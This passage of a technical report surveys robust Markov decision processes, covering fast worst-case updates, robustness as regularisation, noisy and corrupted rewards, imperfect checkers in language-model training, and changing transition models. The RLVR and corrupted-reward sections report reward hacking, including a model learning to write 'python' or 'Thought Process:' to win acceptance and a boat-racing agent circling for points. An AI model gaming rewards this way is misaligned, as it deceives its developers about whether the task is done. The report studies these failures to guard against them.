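$G$ controls the number of rounds needed to evaluate a policy, $C_{\text{in}}$ is the computation needed for the minimisation for one action per state, and $C_{\text{out}}$ is the computation needed for all state-action pairs. The first factor is the number of actions beyond one per state.

Zhong and Ye also show that a single linear program can solve a robust MDP. The standard program for an ordinary MDP finds the smallest values that satisfy $V(s)\ge r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')$ for every action. This program doesn't extend directly to robust MDPs because taking a minimum over models on the right-hand side makes the feasible region non-convex. Grand-Clément gives a linear program for sets of models with flat faces, but its size grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhong and Ye instead write a finite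 run of policy iteration as constraints, which gives a program of polynomial size when the discount factor is fixed.

There is probably no strongly polynomial algorithm that handles every uncertainty set described by linear constraints. Zhong and Ye show that any linear program can be turned into a robust MDP with such a set, so the algorithm would also settle the famous open problem of whether linear programs can be solved in strongly polynomial time.

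### Solving the inner minimisation

Both algorithms repeatedly compute the worst distribution for a state-action pair. A general-purpose solver can find it, but the common uncertainty sets have enough structure to allow much faster methods.

For a total variation ball, nature moves probability from the best next states to the worst. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an example with four next states worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, with nominal probabilities 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The nominal expected value is 2.6. The first 0.2 of the radius moves all the probability out of the best state, which lowers the expected value to 2.0. The next 0.3 moves probability out of the state worth 3 and lowers the expected value to 1.4. A radius of 0.3 therefore gives an expected value of 1.8, and at a radius of 0.9 all the probability is in the worst state.

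The method only needs the next states in order of value. When the reward does not depend on the next state, this order is the same for every state-action pair, and one sort per sweep is enough. A similar method works for intervals. It gives every next state its lower limit, then distributes the remaining probability from the worst state upwards, filling each to its upper limit.

Weights complicate the order of moves in a weighted L1 ball, because changing the probabilities of some next states uses more of the radius than changing others. The best move lowers the expected value most per unit of radius. A second example by Ho and colleagues has states worth 2.9, 0.9, 1.5 and 0, with weights 1, 1, 2 and 2. Each unit of probability moved from the first state to the last lowers the expected value by 2.9 and uses 3 units of radius. Moving it to the second state lowers the value by only 2.0 but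 uses 2 units, so nature makes that move first and later moves the same probability to the last state. Their algorithm starts with a radius of zero and follows the solution as the radius grows, changing the pair of states whenever another move becomes better.

For a Kullback-Leibler ball, the minimisation over a whole distribution reduces to a search over one number, $\beta$. Think of $\beta$ as the price nature pays for each unit of divergence. At a given price, the best distribution multiplies each nominal probability $\hat p_i$ by $e^{-V_i/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, which shifts probability smoothly towards low values. Substituting it back gives the dual problem:

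$$\min_{p:\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,\hat p)\le\rho}\sum_i p_iV_i=\sup_{\beta>0}\Big[-\beta\ln\sum_i\hat p_i\,e^{-V_i/\beta}-\beta\rho\Big].$$

In the earlier example of a machine with minor faults, the next states were worth 50 and 40, with nominal probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. With a radius of 0.044, the best $\beta$ is about 12.3. The weight of the faulty state rises by a factor of 2.25 relative to the other, so the probabilities become 0.8 and 0.2 and the worst-case value is 48. The function in brackets is concave, so bisection can find its maximum. Every value of $\beta$ gives a lower bound on the worst-case value, so a search that stops early will not overestimate it.

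Under contamination, the worst case puts the whole contaminated share $\rho$ on the lowest-valued state, so the algorithm only needs to find that state once per sweep. If that state is worth 0, like the broken machine, contamination is equivalent to reducing the discount factor from $\gamma$ to $\gamma(1-\rho)$. With $\rho=0.1$ for both settings, fast running is worth 36.9 and slow running 29.1. This form of caution shortens the effective horizon, which favours the riskier setting.

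The problem is harder when the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, so that nature chooses independently across states but the actions in each state share a radius. The optimal policy may randomise, and the worst distribution for one action depends on how much of the radius nature uses on the others. Ho and colleagues solve this by guessing the state's value and computing, for each action, the smallest radius nature needs to push that action's value down to the guess. If these radii add up to no more than the shared radius, nature can keep the state's value from exceeding the guess, so they lower the guess. Otherwise they raise it.

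Suppose the fast and slow settings share a total variation radius of 0.11, the sum of the original limits of 0.10 and 0.01. The robust value is then 39.3. To keep the value this low, nature has to use the whole radius, raising the failure probability by 0.072 for fast running and 0.038 for slow running. The operator's best policy is to choose between fast and slow with equal probability at every step. Always running fast would be worth 34.6, and always running slowly 27.6, because nature could then apply the full radius to the one setting in use.

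### Running times and measured speedups

Updating one state in an ordinary MDP with $S$ states and $A$ actions takes time proportional to $SA$. The 2018 algorithms of Ho and colleagues take $O(SA\log S)$ for (s,a)-rectangular L1 sets and $O(SA\log(SA))$ for s-rectangular ones. Ho and colleagues say that general linear programming can take time up to cubic in the number of states, and describe it as prohibitive for problems with only a few hundred states.

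In experiments, the 2018 algorithms were over 1,000 times faster than Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, on small instances, and the gap grew with problem size. The speedup depended on the implementation: a simple version that examined every pair of next states ran about as fast as a commercial solver, and sometimes slower.

Partial policy iteration reduces both the number of updates and the computation each one requires. The 2021 paper reports that the method was several orders of magnitude faster than robust value iteration. Combined with the fast updates, it was many orders of magnitude faster than value iteration with a linear programming solver, the usual method at the time.

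In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) extend the approach to 2-norm balls and to sets based on divergences such as Kullback-Leibler. For each action, they find the smallest sufficient radius by projection, computing the distribution closest to the nominal one that brings the action's value below the guess. Only the projection method then depends on the type of set. They report speedups of several orders of magnitude over leading commercial solvers for 1-norm, 2-norm and divergence-based sets.

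For someone who already solves an ordinary MDP, the relevant comparison is with that MDP, because a speedup over a commercial solver does not measure how much computation robustness adds. The 2026 paper finds that solving the robust version is often slower only by a logarithmic factor. The number of states still limits both, because all these methods store a value for every state.

### Robustness as a penalty

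For some uncertainty sets, the inner minimum can be written as a penalty. The robust problem then looks like an ordinary MDP with an extra regularisation term.

Start with uncertain rewards. Suppose the rewards of the actions in state $s$ form a vector that may differ from the nominal vector by at most $\alpha_s$ in the $p$-norm. An error vector $e$ changes the expected reward of a policy by $\sum_a\pi(a|s)e(a)$. By Hölder's inequality, this can lower the reward by at most $\alpha_s\lVert\pi_s\rVert_q$, where $1/p+1/q=1$, and some error vector reaches the limit. The worst-case expected reward is therefore

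$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,\hat r(s,a)-\alpha_s\lVert\pi_s\rVert_q.$$

With $p=q=2$ and $\alpha_s=1$, a deterministic choice incurs a penalty of 1, while an even split between two actions incurs only 0.71. Splitting helps because nature cannot concentrate the whole error on the action the agent will take. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) uses this relationship to show that MDPs with a penalty on the policy are a special case of robust MDPs with uncertain rewards. If the reward of each action can vary independently, the penalty is a fixed deduction for each action, and randomising brings no benefit.

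Uncertain transitions add a second penalty, which depends on the value function. Let the true distribution be $\hat p+u$, where the error $u$ has a $p$-norm of at most $\beta$. Its entries must add up to zero, since both distributions add up to 1. Subtracting a constant $c$ from every state's value therefore does not affect $\sum_i u_iV_i$, so the expected next value can fall by at most $\beta\lVert V-c\mathbf 1\rVert_q$ for any $c$. The best constant gives the exact penalty, which Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization*, write as

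$$\gamma\,\beta\,\kappa_q(V),\qquad \kappa_q(V)=\min_c\lVert V-c\mathbf 1\rVert_q.$$

The quantity $\kappa_q(V)$ measures how much the value varies between states. For an L1 ball it is half the difference between the highest and lowest values. For an L2 ball it is the square root of the summed squared deviations from the mean.

In the machine example, the fast setting's total variation radius of 0.10 corresponds to an L1 radius of 0.20. When a working machine is worth 47.2, half the range of values is 23.6, so the penalty is $0.9\times0.20\times23.6=4.25$. Subtracting this penalty from the nominal value of 48.3 for one fast step gives 44.0, matching the limit in the table of sweeps.

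If the actions in a state share a radius, the transition penalty is also multiplied by $\lVert\pi_s\rVert_q$. For an L1 ball, this norm is the probability of the most likely action, so tossing a coin between two actions halves the penalty. Kumar and colleagues use this to derive the optimal policy, which ranks the actions by nominal value and takes only those above a threshold. For L1 balls, it gives each of these actions the same probability, which again produces the coin toss and the value of 39.3 for the shared radius. Softmax policies, by contrast, give every action some probability.

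Derman and colleagues use a different penalty because they do not require the errors in the transition probabilities to sum to zero. Their penalty is based on the norm of the value function itself, so adding 100 to the value of every state would increase it, even though this raises the expected value by 100 under any probability distribution. For fast running at a value of 47.2, the penalty would be 8.5 instead of 4.25. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (2023) states that the robust and regularised value functions are exactly equal. This holds for the uncertainty set defined in the paper, but that set may contain transition vectors that are not probability distributions.

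Requiring the errors to sum to zero does not fully solve this, because probabilities must also be non-negative. Both papers assume radii small enough for every model in the set to be valid. In the earlier example with next states worth 4, 3, 2 and 1, a total variation radius of 0.3 breaks this assumption, since the best state has a probability of only 0.2. The formula gives $2.6-0.3\times3=1.7$, but the true worst case is 1.8. At a radius of 0.9, the formula gives −0.1, although no next state is worth less than 1.

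The formula is still a valid lower bound on the one-step worst case, because it minimises over a larger set, but it becomes increasingly pessimistic. Value iteration is also no longer guaranteed to converge, because the proof requires the expected next value to be an average, and it isn't one when some weights are negative. How small the radius must be depends on the problem. Ho and colleagues (2026) note that the method of Derman and colleagues needs radii that shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt S$, which makes it least suitable for large state spaces.

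A transition that has zero probability under the nominal model causes a similar difficulty, because any nonzero radius allows its probability to become negative. If the transition is physically impossible, one can exclude it from the uncertainty set and measure the variation in value only over the states the agent can reach next. Kumar and colleagues make this correction, which also prevents a very bad but unreachable state from increasing the penalty everywhere.

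The transition penalty also changes with the value function, so the algorithm has to recompute it at every sweep. A fixed penalty on the policy alone, such as the entropy bonus in maximum-entropy training, cannot reproduce the worst case over a norm ball of transitions.

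## Uncertain, noisy and corrupted rewards

The calculations so far have mostly taken the rewards as known. In practice, three problems can arise, and they need different remedies. The reward function may be fixed but unknown, for example because the designer can't decide how heavily to penalize a late delivery. The agent may observe the right reward with random noise added, as from an imprecise sensor. Or the observed reward may be systematically wrong in certain states, because of a software bug or tampering.

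Independent reward noise with zero mean does not affect which policy is best, because the Bellman equation contains only the expected reward, which the noise does not change. The noise does slow learning, because the agent has to average it out. If noise dominates the measurements, doubling its standard deviation quadruples the number of observations needed to tell two actions apart.

No amount of data averages away an error that depends on the state or action. In the last section's example, fast running had a nominal value of 52.6 and slow running 50.9. If a faulty meter adds 0.5 to every reward earned at the slow setting, slow running appears to be worth 55.1 and the operator picks the wrong setting. If the meter added 0.5 in every state, broken or working, all values would rise by 5 and the choice would stay the same. (This holds for a process that never ends. Where the agent can end an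 episode, a constant bonus per step makes it worth dragging on.)

### A fixed but unknown reward function

Suppose the transition probabilities are known and the reward function is one of a set $\mathcal R$ of candidates. Let $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ be the visit frequency of a state-action pair, meaning the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with a visit at time $t$ counted as $\gamma^t$. The return is then

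$$R(\pi,r)=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The visit frequencies depend on the policy and the transitions but not on the rewards. For a given policy, the return is therefore a weighted sum of the rewards, and finding the worst reward function means minimising a linear function over $\mathcal R$. Grand-Clément shows that this linearity makes rectangularity unnecessary. Uncertain transitions are harder because changing the transitions in one state alters how often the agent visits the other states.

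The agent's side of the problem is also linear if we choose the visit frequencies directly instead of the policy. With $K$ candidate reward functions and starting probabilities $p_0$, the whole problem is a linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\mu\ge0,\;z}\quad & z\\ \text{subject to}\quad & z\le\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)\quad\text{for } k=1,\dots,K,\\ & \sum_a\mu(s',a)=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.\end{aligned}$$

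The first set of constraints makes $z$ the return under the worst candidate. The second makes the visits to each state equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. The optimal policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_b\mu(s,b)$. This policy is stationary, and no history-dependent policy has a higher worst-case return, because stationary policies can produce every set of visit frequencies that history-dependent ones can.

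Grand-Clément's smallest example has one state and two actions. Either the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0, or the other way round. An agent that takes the first action with probability $x$ has a worst-case return of $\min\{x,1-x\}/(1-\gamma)$, which is highest at $x=1/2$. With a discount factor of 0.9, this policy guarantees a return of 5, whereas always taking the same action guarantees only 0. This result depends on the link between the two rewards. If each reward could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 independently of the other, both would be 0 in the worst case, and every policy would have a worst-case return of 0.

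A drawback of linked rewards is that the best policy may depend on where the agent starts. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one state offers a gamble that pays well exactly when rewards in the other state are low. An agent equally likely to start in either state takes the gamble half the time, to insure against low rewards in the other state. An agent certain to start in the state with the gamble doesn't face that risk, so it never gambles.

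The agent in the one-state example keeps tossing a coin forever because a history-dependent policy, as usually defined, can use past states and actions but not past rewards. If the agent can also use past rewards, it can toss a coin once, learn from the first reward which action is rewarded, and take that action from then on. This raises its return from 5 to $\tfrac12+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, or 9.5.

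This improvement in the guarantee disappears if nature may also choose any mixture of the two reward functions. Nature can then give both actions a reward of 0.5, which fixes the return at 5 whatever the agent does. Grand-Clément proves that if the set of rewards is convex and compact, observing them does not raise the best guaranteed return. Observing them can still be worthwhile. In the example, the agent that observes its rewards has the same guarantee of 5 and gets 9.5 if nature chooses one of the original reward functions.

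Much of this convenience is lost when the transitions are uncertain too. The return is not linear in the transition probabilities, so we need rectangularity again. If the reward depends on the next state, the expected reward of one step is a sum of products of uncertain probabilities and uncertain rewards, and a convex set of models can produce a non-convex set of expected rewards. Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating a fixed policy is then NP-hard in general, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. The proof reduces the NP-hard problem of finding the largest group of mutually connected points in a network to a one-step decision problem of this type.

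Designers usually avoid the difficulty by letting rewards and transitions vary separately for each state-action pair. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) do this in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, using a planner that simulates trajectories down a growing tree. They put one ball around each nominal reward distribution and another around each nominal transition distribution, and use the lowest expected reward in the robust Bellman update. The error of the value estimate at the root of the tree shrinks with the square root of the number of simulations, as in ordinary tree search. Treating each pair separately makes the computation easy, but it rules out links between pairs, such as a fuel price that is the same in every state.

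### Correcting noise with known error rates

Many rewards are binary, because a sensor or an inspector reports success or failure and is sometimes wrong. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, study errors whose rates are the same in every state. Let $e_-$ be the false-positive rate, the probability that a true 0 appears as a 1, and let $e_+$ be the false-negative rate, the probability that a true 1 appears as a 0. The idea is to replace an observed 1 by some number $a$ and an observed 0 by some number $b$, so that the average equals the true reward in both cases:

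$$(1-e_+)\,a+e_+\,b=1,\qquad e_-\,a+(1-e_-)\,b=0.$$

Solving these two equations gives

$$a=\frac{1-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-},\qquad b=\frac{-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}.$$

With a 10% false-positive rate and a 20% false-negative rate, the correction replaces an observed reward of 1 with 1.286 and an observed reward of 0 with −0.143. The corrected reward then averages $0.8\times1.286-0.2\times0.143=1$ for a true success and $0.1\times1.286-0.9\times0.143=0$ for a true failure. With more than two reward levels, the error rates form a matrix $C$ whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the probability that level $j$ appears as level $k$. Multiplying the vector of true reward levels by the inverse of $C$ gives the replacement values.

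Any learning algorithm can use the replacement values in place of the observed rewards. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning, which updates an estimate of each action's value after every step, still converges to the optimal values. The replacement increases the variance, since the two possible rewards are now 1.43 apart instead of 1. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$, which is about 2 in this example and 25 if both error rates are 40%. If the two rates add up to 1, the observed reward carries no information about the true one, and the formula divides by zero.

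With two reward levels, the correction may not be needed. The average observed reward of an action is $e_-$ plus $1-e_+-e_-$ times its true average, so the better action still has the higher observed average as long as the error rates add up to less than 1. With three levels, such errors can make the worse action look better. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0, while a risky one gives 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.2. If 30% of the 1s appear as −1, the risky action has an observed average of −0.16 and the agent prefers the safe one. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) makes the same point about error matrices in general, and extends them to continuous rewards by dividing the reward range into intervals.

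The correction also matters when the agent's actions affect how long an episode lasts. In CartPole, a standard test problem, the agent balances a pole on a cart and earns 1 for every step, up to 200. Wang and colleagues changed some of these rewards to −1. If more than half are −1, the average reward is negative, so the agent maximizes its observed reward by letting the pole fall immediately. Consistent with this, at a noise level of 0.7, a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) scored 17.2 using the observed rewards and 185.8 using the corrected ones. At 0.1, the correction made little difference, and plain Q-learning scored 170.0 without it and 165.8 with it.

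They also trained agents on five Atari video games with PPO, a widely used algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. With known error rates, the correction raised the average score by 70% at a noise level of 0.1 and by 120% at 0.3. With estimated rates, the gains were 85% and 81%. But on Seaquest, the score fell from 409 to 262 with estimated rates at a noise level of 0.3. Each setting had only three training runs, so the averages across games are more reliable than the results for single games. In further CartPole tests, smoothing the rewards without correcting them generally failed to find the best policy, as we would expect when the errors do not average to zero.

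Wang and colleagues collect repeated rewards for each state-action pair and treat the most frequent one as the true reward. They then estimate the error rates from the share of observations that differ from it. This works only if the true reward of each pair is deterministic and is observed more often than any other value. A machine that succeeds 80% of the time and has an accurate sensor produces the same data as one that always succeeds but has a sensor with a 20% false-negative rate. Distinguishing the two requires an independent check on some of the outcomes.

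### Training language models with imperfect checkers

Developers now face the same problem when they train language models on mathematics and programming. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a question, and an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 to each answer it accepts and 0 to the rest. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. It then makes the answers whose result is positive more likely.

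*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of these checkers and their errors. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, one rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as the checker rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Because of small differences in software, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference answer.

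If the errors are random, subtracting the group's average removes the constant part and leaves the learning signal multiplied by $J$, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. Wang and colleagues divide by the same quantity. $J$ is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker above and 0.50 for the language model. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) examines whether such noise changes only the speed of learning or also the final accuracy. According to an analysis that Gupta and Joshi summarise, learning is slower when $J$ is positive, drifts when it is zero, and collapses when it is negative.

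The measured results are less tidy. Gupta and Joshi collect the following scores from experiments by Lv, Rad, Xu and Egashira:

| Error in the reward | Score with the error | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards flipped for 40% of questions (Lv, mathematics) | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Random, $J=0.3$, mostly false negatives (Rad, code) | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Random, $J=0.3$, mostly false positives (Rad, code) | 14.6 | 20.8 |
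| Correct answers rejected by a rule-based checker (Xu) | 51.8 | 54.5 |
| Wrong answers accepted if they contain "python" (Egashira, arithmetic) | 0.6 | 85.6 |

Random errors lowered the scores, although training had a fixed budget and may have stopped too early. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same $J$, which the simple theory does not predict. The model also matters. In Lv's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though $J$ was 0.4.

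Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute earlier evidence that training on wrong answers does little harm. Shao and colleagues had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong reference answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang examined 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. After a fuller check with language models and by hand, they removed 16.4% of the data and retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. Its accuracy was 9.0% lower than with clean data on MATH-500, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

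Natural errors caused a similar loss. In a random sample of 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, 372 needed correction. Training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones, across five models.

The two sides report similar numbers but draw different conclusions. Flipping 40% of the rewards lowered the score of Lv's model on MATH-500 by 3.8 points, and Zhu and Kang report a loss of just over 3% when half of the reference answers are wrong. Lv emphasises that the model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% despite the noise. Because the model started so low, much of this gain may come from learning the answer format. Zhu and Kang's comparison with format-only rewards suggests that a model can gain this way even when the labels are useless.

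Researchers also disagree about what sort of error to study. Zhu and Kang object that random flips are a poor model of a deterministic checker. If the reference answer is wrong, the checker makes the same mistake every time, so more samples do not help. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) adds that the effect of a wrong reference answer depends on whether the model can produce it. If the model never does, every answer in the group gets 0 and the model learns nothing from the question. If it does, training reinforces the mistake. Zhu and Kang took their wrong reference answers from the model's own outputs, which makes those answers especially harmful.

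This distinction does not explain every result. Zhu and Kang also used random whole numbers as reference answers, which a model should rarely match, and accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. One possible reason is how GRPO scales rewards. If one answer out of 16 matches by luck, dividing by the small standard deviation turns its reward into an advantage of almost 4, so rare chance matches have a large effect.

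Papers also disagree about whether corrections help. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adapt reward replacement to GRPO and also derive a correction that reweights the terms of the gradient. The reweighting needs only the false-negative rate, which they estimate during training with an appeals mechanism. Both corrections improved results under artificial and real checker errors, and the reweighting was more stable under heavy noise. Zhu and Kang tested the reweighting with half of the reference answers wrong and found no significant benefit over plain GRPO. Both findings can be correct, because the method assumes that error rates do not depend on the question, and wrong reference answers violate this assumption. Replacing rewards has no effect if it is done before GRPO standardises them and the error rates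 are the same for the whole group, because standardising undoes any shift or rescaling.

The last row of the table shows a different kind of failure, in which the model learned to write "python" because that earned the reward and almost stopped solving the problems. Whether this happens depends on how easily the model discovers the trigger and how reliably the trigger earns the reward. In the same experiments, accuracy held at 64.3% when any answer that opened with "Certainly" was accepted, and the model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. This kind of failure can also occur without a deliberately planted error. When another team used a language model as the judge, 94% of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. The judge's error rate on ordinary answers before training is a poor predictor of this failure, because training pushes the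 model toward the answers that the judge gets wrong.

### Corruption that depends on the state

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives a general model of corrupted rewards. Each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and an unknown corruption function maps the true reward to the observed one. One of the paper's examples is an agent trained on a boat-racing game, which learned to score highly by circling in a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets, even though it lost every race.

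Without some assumption about the corruption, no agent can be guaranteed to do well. Every environment has a mirror image in which each true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the observations stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, and its true rewards in them add up to 1 per step, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Regret is the true reward lost compared with an agent that knows the environment. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the worst-case regret of any policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

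Limiting the number of corrupt states does not by itself guarantee low regret. Suppose the agent knows that at most two states are corrupt and reasons correctly about this. It can still learn about each state's reward only from that state. After visiting all the states, it will settle on the one whose observed reward looks most promising, which in the worst case is corrupt. With $n$ states that might be corrupt, the average regret per step can reach $1-1/n$, which is 0.99 for 100 states.

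The agent can solve the problem if it can learn about a state's reward from other states. For example, a cleaning robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reward. If it can ask a person in the kitchen what reward standing in the shower should get, the short circuit does not affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states when at most $q$ are corrupt. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. The theorem covers faulty sensors, but not a person whose judgement is wrong wherever the robot asks.

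Where no such information is available, the agent can limit the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent explores all the states, then picks one at random among those with an observed reward of at least $\delta$ and stays there. Suppose that at least a share $1-\delta$ of the states pass this test, and that $q$ of the $S$ states are corrupt. The chance of picking an uncorrupted state is then at least $1-q/((1-\delta)S)$, and an uncorrupted state pays at least $\delta$. The best threshold is $\delta=1-\sqrt{q/S}$, which limits the average regret per step to

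$$1-\Big(1-\sqrt{q/S}\Big)^2.$$

The loss grows with the amount of corruption, from 0.06 when 0.1% of the states are corrupt to 0.19 at 1% and 0.53 at 10%. The result depends on the strong assumptions that high rewards are plentiful and that the agent can stay in any state. Everitt and colleagues have a version without the second assumption, but they say it is impractical because it has to evaluate every stationary policy. Ordinary random exploration doesn't give the same protection, because if 99 out of 100 actions lead to the corrupt state, an agent that chooses actions at random will usually end up there.

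One can also measure corruption by the total amount $B$ by which an adversary changes the observed rewards. Suppose an agent tries two actions equally often and there is no ordinary noise. After $n$ tries of each, the adversary can have changed the difference between their average rewards by at most $B/n$. A cautious agent drops an action only when its average is lower by more than $B/n$. If the true difference is $\Delta$, the agent drops the worse action after trying it at most about $2B/\Delta$ times. Each try loses $\Delta$ in reward, so the total loss is at most about $2B$. This bound is reassuring if the tampering is brief. A permanent fault, such as the shower sensor's, adds to $B$ on every visit, so the bound grows in proportion to the number of visits.

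### When the intended reward is not among the candidates

The linear program from the start of this section, which optimizes for the worst of several listed reward functions, gives a guarantee under corruption only if the intended reward is in the list or close to it. By the reward term of the simulation lemma, if some candidate differs from the intended reward by at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the true return is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the guaranteed value. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the difference is not small in any of their examples. A corrupt state may appear to give the maximum reward when its intended reward is zero, which makes $\varepsilon$ close to 1 and the bound uninformative.

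Suppose in each boat race the agent can either circle, hitting 10 targets without finishing, or race properly, hitting 4 targets and finishing. The designer is unsure whether a target should be worth 1 or 0.5, so both versions are candidate rewards. Circling is better under both, so the robust policy circles. If the designer adds a third candidate that gives 10 for finishing and nothing for targets, the best policy circles in 62% of races and guarantees an average of about 3.8 per race. If the designer wanted the boat to finish, this is better than the 0 from always circling, but far below the 10 from always racing properly.

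Including every possible reward function in the set does not help either. One of them is 0 everywhere, so the worst-case return of every policy would be at most 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it would be exactly 0, and the max-min criterion would rank racing and circling equally.

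## Transition probabilities that change over time

The robust value from the start of this report assumes that nature picks one model and keeps it. Real transition probabilities can also change while the agent acts, for example as a machine wears out or customers change their habits. Every transition the agent observes is evidence about later ones if the model is unknown but fixed, but past transitions may be no guide to the next if nature can pick a new model at every step.

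Changing transition probabilities need no special treatment if they are drawn independently at every step from a known distribution, because the agent can plan in an ordinary MDP that uses their average. The problem becomes difficult when a change persists or depends on what the agent has done.

### What the agent gains by learning the model

Grand-Clément gives an example with three states. In the start state the agent chooses between two actions, one leading to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0. From either state the agent returns to the start one step later. The two possible models differ only in which action leads to the good state.

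A stationary policy can do no better than toss a coin on every visit to the start. It then reaches the good state half the time, and with a discount factor of 0.9 its value is

$$\frac12\cdot\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}=2.37.$$

A history-dependent policy can toss the coin once, see where the action leads, and choose correctly from then on. If the model is fixed, its value is

$$\gamma\Big(\frac12+\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^2}\Big)=4.29,$$

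compared with 4.74 for an agent that knows the model from the beginning.

Suppose instead that nature chooses the model again on every visit, before the agent acts. Nature knows the policy, so it can pick the model in which the agent's more likely action fails, and no policy can guarantee more than 2.37. The policy that learned from its first transition guarantees only 0.45, the value of the first coin toss. Its later actions are predictable, so nature can reverse the model after the first visit and send the agent to the bad state on every later visit.

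| Policy | Guarantee if the model is fixed | Guarantee if it can switch |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin on every visit | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Learn from the first transition | 4.29 | 0.45 |

If nature may fix any mixture of the two models, learning no longer raises the best guarantee, just as with uncertain rewards. The best guarantee is again 2.37, although the policy that learns from its first transition earns between 2.37 and 4.29, depending on the mixture.

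### What nature knows when it chooses

To analyse a changing model, we have to specify what nature can observe before it picks the probabilities for the next step. Grand-Clément distinguishes three cases. In all of them, nature's choices can depend on the past, and every choice must be consistent with the same uncertainty set $\mathcal U$.

| Nature chooses | Fixed-model problem with the same value | Best policy for the agent |
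|---|---|---|
| After seeing the state and action | Worst fixed model in the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set containing $\mathcal U$ | Stationary, no need to randomise |
| After seeing the state, before the action | Worst fixed model in the smallest s-rectangular set containing $\mathcal U$, with the agent limited to stationary policies | Stationary, may randomise |
| Before seeing the state | Same as the row above if $\mathcal U$ is s-rectangular; otherwise there may be none | May have to change over time |

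In the middle row, restricting the agent to stationary policies makes no difference if the s-rectangular set is convex. If the set is not convex, a history-dependent policy may do better against a fixed model, as in the three-state example. If $\mathcal U$ is (s,a)-rectangular, all three cases have the same value and the same optimal policies as the ordinary robust problem.

Nature's side of the problem is itself an MDP, as in robust policy evaluation. Against a stationary policy, this MDP has a stationary solution, so nature cannot lower the agent's worst-case return further by changing its choice from one visit to the next. A robust policy computed for an (s,a)-rectangular set therefore already protects against any change within that set, including changes that react to the agent, without modifying the algorithm.

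However, replacing $\mathcal U$ with a rectangular set can make the problem much more pessimistic. In the three-state example, if nature sees the action first, it can send the agent to the bad state after either action, so every policy has a guarantee of 0. In the equivalent fixed model, both actions lead to the bad state, which is not true in either of the original models.

When transition probabilities are linked across states, a model that changes over time can be worse for the agent than any fixed one. Grand-Clément's example is a chain with two states and a single action, where the agent earns 1 whenever the state stays the same. The chain starts in the first state. Nature controls one number $x$, the probability that the next state is the first one. This probability is the same from both states, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular.

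If $x$ is fixed, the first step earns $x$ on average. After that, the chain stays where it is with probability $x^2+(1-x)^2$, because consecutive states are independent. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later steps have a total weight of 9, so the value is

$$x+9\big(x^2+(1-x)^2\big).$$

When $x$ is fixed, the lowest value is 4.99, at $x=17/36$. If nature can instead alternate between $x=0$ and $x=1$, the state changes on every step and the value is 0. Nature can do this without observing the current state, because its previous choice determined that state.

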